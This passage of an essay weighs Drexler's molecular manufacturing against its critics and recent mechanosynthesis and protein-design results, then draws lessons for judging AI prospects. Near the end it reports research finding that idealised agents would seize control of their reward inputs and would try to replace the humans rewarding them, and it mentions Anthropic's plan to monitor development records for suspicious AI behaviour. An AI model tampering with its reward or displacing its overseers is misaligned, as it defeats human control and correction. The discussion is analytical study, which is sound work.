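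In the most revealing exchange, Laurence Eaves asked from the audience what would turn the cogs in the animated nanofactory, and invited the speakers to draw the circuit. Hall described a motor with an electrically charged rotor, driven by changing voltages on two wires. Moriarty asked whether the wires were metal, which tends to diffuse at room temperature. Hall suggested conducting carbon nanotubes instead and said that he and Drexler were still discussing the details.

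### Did these critics use the wrong standards?

For the most part, the scientists were not wrong. Smalley disputed facts about chemistry, and a design that depends on impossible reactions fails by anyone's standards. Jones compared two ways of building a machine and judged one less promising. Requests for a circuit diagram, a list of suitable materials or a way to keep dirt out are ones an engineer would make at a design review. Jones granted that Drexler's approach probably broke no physical law but still called it "the least likely to deliver results".

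Drexler's explanation fits other people better. Jones himself observed in Physics World that many scientists had dismissed nanoscale robots as too absurd to consider. The 2006 committee placed the work outside the mainstream of both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. Drexler gives nearly the same reason for why nobody felt responsible for assessing it.

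### From one hydrogen atom to eighteen carbons

As well as criticising, Moriarty proposed the theme for a British research competition, which Jones announced in *Software control of matter at the atomic and molecular scale*. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council brought 20 to 30 researchers together for a week and set aside £1.5 million for the best ideas. Jones reported the outcome in 2007 in *New projects for the Software Control of Matter*. One team planned to assemble small devices by positioning molecules, and another planned to write software to direct such work. A third planned to copy the ribosome, according to the Foresight Institute's *UK takes lead in the nanotechnology that matters*. The University of Southampton's *Software-controlled assembly of oligomers* records that the third project led to papers on DNA chemistry between 2012 and 2015 and is no longer active.

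In 2008 Moriarty, the critic who had complained most loudly about the lack of experiments, began a separate project on diamond mechanosynthesis. It grew out of a long correspondence with Robert Freitas, Drexler's ally. The same council paid for it with public money, but the sums were small. The American programme was spending about $1.1 billion a year in 2006, more than 350 times the whole budget of the 2007 competition.

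One obstacle was the microscope's metal tip. Researchers seldom know how the atoms at its end are arranged, and a reaction is hard to repeat if one of the reactants keeps changing. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company with a large team and co-authors including Freitas and Ralph Merkle, solved this by inverting the usual setup. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, scattered tall, three-legged molecules over a silicon surface and used a flat piece of silicon as the probe. The chemists know the molecules' structure because they made them. Each upright molecule produces an image of the probe and can also react with it.

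To remove a hydrogen atom, Barrera and colleagues used a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from one of these molecules, leaving a reactive carbon end. They lined up this end with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero, and brought the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. When the gap is small enough, the energy barrier to the reaction disappears and the hydrogen moves across. This worked in 27 of 28 trials. The experiment met Moriarty's challenge of twenty years earlier, though on silicon rather than diamond.

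The company then began to build things. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on hydrogen-covered silicon, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They used a voltage to clear two hydrogen atoms from each site, but formed the new bonds by movement alone. A molecule carrying the carbon pair touches the surface, bonds to it, and leaves the pair behind as it pulls away. They also added a second pair on top of the first, making a four-carbon chain. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

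| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

A month later the company published messier results for bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the same tool molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. In some places the remaining silicon atoms then rearranged themselves, as Moriarty had warned. But after the team replaced a single germanium atom in the tool with carbon, the tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 attempts at 77 degrees. With this tool, the team took out about ten atoms in an L shape and could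 remove a stray atom left by a mistake.

These results count against Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs something like an enzyme and a liquid, because the tool held a reactive carbon pair and released it in the right place in a vacuum. Smalley's prediction that very few reactions would work still stands, since the list so far consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding carbon pairs. The gap between 93 and 54 percent supports Moriarty's view that success would depend on a careful choice of surface. CBN hopes to sell the technology and has not made the data public, so other laboratories will have to repeat the work with their own tools.

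A factory would need far higher reliability. If the four success rates in the table are independent, the whole sequence, which places only eight atoms, succeeds about 70 percent of the time. At 93 percent per step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A part that takes a million steps needs fewer than one uncorrected error per million steps to come out perfect even half the time. CBN is also far slower than the million steps a second that Drexler predicted. Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair, and the researchers take an image after every approach to see what happened. Nobody has yet used the method to make a moving part or a machine that makes other machines.

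### The protein route

Drexler's original 1981 plan began with proteins rather than microscopes. Hall reminded the Nottingham audience of this, and Moriarty said it seemed "an even less likely route" to diamond machinery. Jones thought the two approaches incompatible, because one depends on soft materials in water and the other on rigid materials kept dry.

For decades the plan was stuck at its first step, because chemists could rarely work out which chain of amino acids would fold into the shape they wanted. In 2024, eleven years after *Radical Abundance*, Drexler argued that AI had reopened the route by making protein design practical. Progress since then supports him on protein design. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping supply sequences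 and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

A success rate of 11 percent is manageable, since a laboratory can make a hundred designs and keep the eleven that work. But binding is only a small part of what an assembler does. A protein binds when its surface fits the target well enough for the two to stick together after they meet by chance in water. An assembler would have to pick up a reactive molecule, carry it to a particular site, hold it at the right angle while a bond forms, let go, and return for the next one. It would have to repeat this many thousands of times without picking up the wrong molecule, and its parts would have to work together.

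Proteins also flex, which helps them bind but makes it harder for them to hold something still to within a fraction of an atom's width. Since most proteins need water, the first protein machines would have to build parts for a second generation that can work without it. Drexler's plan allows for this step. AI has made the starting materials much easier to obtain, but nobody has shown that machines that need water can build ones that don't.

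### Possible, but how soon?

The economist Robin Hanson separated the question of whether APM was possible from the question of when it would arrive, which Drexler's critics and supporters often treated as one. Writing about *Radical Abundance* in 2013, he accepted that the physics allowed APM but guessed that it would take another one to three centuries. Someone who holds that view can agree with Drexler about what is possible and still see little reason to pay for a development programme now.

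Drexler argued that year that the worst obstacles were institutional, and the experiments partly support him. A well-staffed team with one goal, backed by a company and the Canadian government, got further than scattered academic projects had. But the team also faced a technical obstacle, because it had to invent a new kind of microscopy before it could repeat a single reaction reliably.

Drexler's own early forecasts were much too optimistic. At the 1992 Senate hearing, he told Al Gore that major, large-scale applications within 15 years would not be surprising. That period ended in 2007, the year the British council chose projects to explore the first steps. Some of his supporters were even more optimistic. Moriarty mentioned claims in 2005 that a crash programme could produce a working nanofactory in less than a decade. No such programme took place, so nobody tested those claims directly.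 But the first mechanical removal of a hydrogen atom to meet Moriarty's challenge, which was supposed to be the easy part, came two decades later.

The 2006 committee calculated that chipmakers, using a related technology, would be patterning single atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046, if they kept halving the size of the smallest features on a chip every five years. It added that this depended on many things nobody could predict, including whether anyone would want the result. Jones also questioned the demand at Nottingham. He said that cheap everyday goods were already available from IKEA, and that the strong demand was for clean energy, medicine and computing, where other kinds of nanotechnology looked likely to produce results first.

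## What does the case show about judging the prospects of AI?

Drexler drew his lesson for AI mostly after *Radical Abundance*. The book's last chapter is titled "Changing Our Conversation about the Future", according to Barnes & Noble's contents list, and he hoped the book would lead to "a more realistic, coherent view of our future". But the conversation he asked for in 2013 was about APM. In his opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, he wanted people to evaluate APM's prospects, spread that knowledge and act on it. His statements about AI and the fate of nanotechnology come from a 2018 talk and an undated essay that was online by March 2026.

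Drexler included a chapter on AI, "Thinking Machines", in *Engines of Creation*, and around 1990 he discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he told a London conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI. "Now it's the other way around", he said. He made the remark in passing and didn't explain the change, but his examples were working systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. This suggests that AI probably became respectable because it had started to work, not because people had become better at judging ideas on paper.

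Most of the talk was about a different mistake, imagining superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. Drexler expected a wide range of systems that each perform a limited task, which he called comprehensive AI services. One of his examples was a translation program that contains more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has, but only turns one string of text into another. Research is also a collection of tasks, so AI could automate it piece by piece and speed up AI development without any one system rewriting itself. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the full argument in 2019, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

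### Rounding to false

In *When Ideas Round to False*, on his site AI Prospects, Drexler explains how a society can lose a good idea. Many ideas are true only under certain conditions, and people drop the conditions as they pass the ideas on. For example, economists can defend the claim that markets allocate resources well when there is competition, prices are transparent and nobody outside a transaction bears its costs. Without those conditions, the claim becomes the false slogan that markets always allocate resources well.

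Drexler describes three modes of failure. In the first, people believe the false version because the original was credible, as with the market slogan. In the second, they see that it is false and reject the original along with it. In the third, the same rejection happens across a whole society. The false version becomes the only one most people know, experts repeatedly debunk it, and their attacks do the most damage to the original idea.

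Drexler uses molecular manufacturing as his case study. He had proposed guiding chemical reactions by restricting how molecules move. The popular press turned this into "building atom by atom", and then into robots with fingers that stack atoms like toy bricks. Drexler agrees that such robots are absurd, because an atom that forms strong bonds can't simply be picked up and put down. But the chemists' objection also lost its qualifications and became the claim that no nanoscale machinery can build anything with atomic precision, which living cells disprove.

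Drexler's 2013 book gives a different explanation, that scientists judge engineering designs by the wrong test. In the essay, he says they applied a good test to a design other than the one proposed. The book's explanation calls for reviewers who think like engineers, while the essay's calls for reviewers of any kind who have checked what the proposal says. The book did contain part of the later explanation, since according to FEE's review, Drexler blames Smalley in the footnotes for many of the misunderstandings about nanobots. In the essay, he adds a general mechanism and acknowledges that the chemists were right about the robots.

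Drexler's explanation for the dismissal doesn't account for his best critics. Jones knew *Nanosystems*, and Moriarty accepted computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules before he asked for the missing details. Drexler also quotes only the favourable parts of the 2006 review.

He writes that the same pattern applies to much of what he has published on the site, which is mainly about AI. He advises gatekeepers, the experts who decide which ideas deserve a hearing, to check whether they are rejecting the concept or a cartoon of it, and to ask what they have failed to understand before they ask what is wrong with the idea. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide on the blog Strange Cities, supports him, arguing that people who find his AI writing obviously wrong have almost always misread it, often by simplifying it. Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be an agent,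 and a hurried reader could remember this as a prediction that there will be no agents. But he told the London audience that "agents are great" and that many services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents.

But the guide also lists questions on which Drexler says little: what happens where people want agents, how much power will go to the few companies that can afford the largest models, and how the world he describes might go badly wrong. These are gaps in his actual proposal, so his advice to gatekeepers needs a limit. Otherwise, any author could dismiss any critic for misrepresenting the idea. A fair rule would require the critic to state the idea in terms its author accepts, and the author then to answer the objection. Smalley's 2001 article fails that test, but his last letter in 2003, on the difficulty of steering reactive molecules, passes it.

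### Who created the nanobot?

In his essay, Drexler blames the popular press for the cartoon and says that Smalley's article misrepresented his ideas, but he leaves out his own book, *Engines of Creation*. In a *Book Review* of *Radical Abundance*, a blogger objects that the public thinks of nanobots because *Engines* described them and is much easier to read than *Nanosystems*. The blogger had expected Drexler to admit this in the 2013 book, and perhaps to explain what was wrong with the early design, but found only "eye rolling".

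A good explanation was available. The assemblers of 1986 had tiny arms, and each carried a general-purpose computer that accounted for most of its atoms. A factory doesn't need such a computer, because the conveyor's layout fixes the order of operations. It can also enclose a molecule in a tube, which restricts the molecule's movement better than an arm does.

Others helped Drexler spread the image of stacking atoms. In 1989 two IBM researchers used a microscope tip to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's name. According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay on the field's history, this took 22 hours at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the resulting picture became one of the most famous in science. When President Clinton announced the NNI, he quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms "one by one the way we want them". The government was therefore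 promoting the idea of stacking atoms while its programme managers were trying to distance themselves from Drexler.

Drexler's defenders can reply that a robotic arm with a loaded tool differs from a finger gripping an atom, because in his 2003 example a chemical reaction moves the carbon atom from the tool to the workpiece. That is a fair answer to Smalley, whose chemical objections were about the fingers. It doesn't support Drexler's complaint about swarms of nanobots, because Drexler's own book described a small robot that copies itself.

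### A threshold met in advance

The lesson applies best to AI when an assessor refuses to consider a prospect until somebody has demonstrated it. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did the opposite and considered a prospect before anyone had demonstrated it. Drexler did not make this comparison with molecular manufacturing.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models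 and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on what it had observed from current models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

Expectations should count because the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over. In October the company warned investors that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. A rule that required an observed doubling would delay the precautions until after the change they were meant for. Anyone who refuses to think about APM until a factory exists has the same problem.

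The observed evidence was also inconclusive. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR, in a companion assessment published the same day as the review, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, a year would bring between about 16 months and three years of progress at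 the old pace.

METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, which is good evidence for what Drexler said in 2018. Anthropic does not think it is close to having a model that could replace all its researchers, so the speed-up came from automating part of the work, as he expected.

Even so, Anthropic was making a forecast, while Drexler was doing exploratory engineering. He calculated what machines could do and gave no date. He told an audience at the Oxford Martin School that the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown", and that policymakers should not rely on them to fix climate change, according to the school's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's forecast properly, whereas anyone could look for mistakes in *Nanosystems*. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic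 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. METR saw that evidence and still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. That would be worth doing even if the forecast date turned out to be a year or two too early. But an investor who had to rely on the date would need to see the evidence for it.

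### Trained models and design margins

In other respects AI is in a very different position from molecular manufacturing. Drexler had calculations, while AI companies have products whose progress outsiders can measure. They also have money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to $895.4 billion of computing. That is about 20 times the highest estimate of NNI funding since 2001 in the essay on nanotechnology's history, though Anthropic's commitments cover future spending. Institutions have not ignored AI, so Drexler's complaint applies better to neglected proposals within the field, and his own services model may be one of them.

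His method is also hard to apply to current AI, because a design margin requires parts that behave predictably. An engineer can make a bracket 50 percent stronger than necessary, but nobody knows how to build a similar margin into a model's honesty. Developers train a model and then test what it can do, rather than assembling it from parts of known strength. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

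Drexler's distinction between theories and designs is still useful for judging AI, but capability and safety need different standards. An assessor can apply the engineer's standard to what AI can do, since one working system proves that it can do a task. The claim that a model is safe needs the scientist's standard because it covers every situation the model will meet, which means that a single failure disproves it and no number of successes can prove it.

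Muehlhauser and Hibbard avoided the problem of trained models by studying idealised agents. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they began with AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable way the world might be, gives simpler possibilities more weight, updates the weights as it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on intelligence, which researchers define as:

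intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over all computable environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard considered only finite versions.

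Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of these agents would take control of their own inputs to get the maximum reward. They compare the agents to laboratory rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuitry instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by people would try to replace them with something more reliable. Hibbard found a way for an agent to avoid the first problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and pursues goals defined in its own model of the world rather than a reward signal.

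Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they are stretching Drexler's definition, and the stretch is large. Drexler calculated a lower limit on what a machine built from understood parts could achieve, while AIXI is an upper limit on what any agent could achieve. Their results apply to a trained model only as far as it resembles the idealised agent. The results are a good guide to which hazards to look for, but a poor guide to how likely those hazards are.

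### The lesson about hype

Other writers think nanotechnology shows the danger of believing too much in a technology. In 2002 the US standards agency projected a market of more than $1 trillion by 2015, according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s*. Its author, who studied nanotechnology in India and initially sided with Drexler, argues that the idea of tiny machines failed but the research continued without it. Companies sold televisions with quantum dots and vaccines carried by fatty nanoparticles, but seldom used the word "nano". Long-term public funding gave the science time to mature.

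The author doubts that AI could manage this so easily. The field's name evokes a thinking machine, the chatbot is both the famous demonstration and the product, and most of the money is private. If the public stopped believing in human-level AI, the author would expect valuations to crash even if the technology remained useful. That is a reasonable warning to investors, but it has little bearing on Drexler's proposal. Quantum dots and vaccines count as successes for nanotechnology only under the broad official definition, and neither tested whether machines can build things by guiding molecules.

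In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Jones also worries about hype. He calls Drexler "interestingly wrong" and believes the American scientific establishment treated him unfairly. But he shares Becker's concern about "reflexive contrarianism", the habit some very rich technologists have of treating disagreement with experts as a virtue. He also complains that the meaning of artificial general intelligence has slipped from a machine with its own motives to one that can do any economically useful work. The essay on nanotechnology describes the opposite shift, in which believers choose a harder test each time a machine passes one. Both shifts make predictions hard to score, which is a good reason to write down a threshold in advance, as Anthropic did.

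Jones is right to distrust the contrarians, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 radical proposals are sound, and that experts reject 6 of those 10 and 81 of the other 90. Only 6 of the 87 rejected proposals are sound, or about 7 percent, so a rejected proposal is slightly less likely to be sound than one picked at random. If the experts looked only at caricatures of the proposals and rejected all 100, their opinion would be worthless and the chance would stay at 10 percent. Rejection would make a proposal more likely to be sound only if experts rejected sound proposals at a higher rate than unsound ones, and Drexler gives no evidence that they do.
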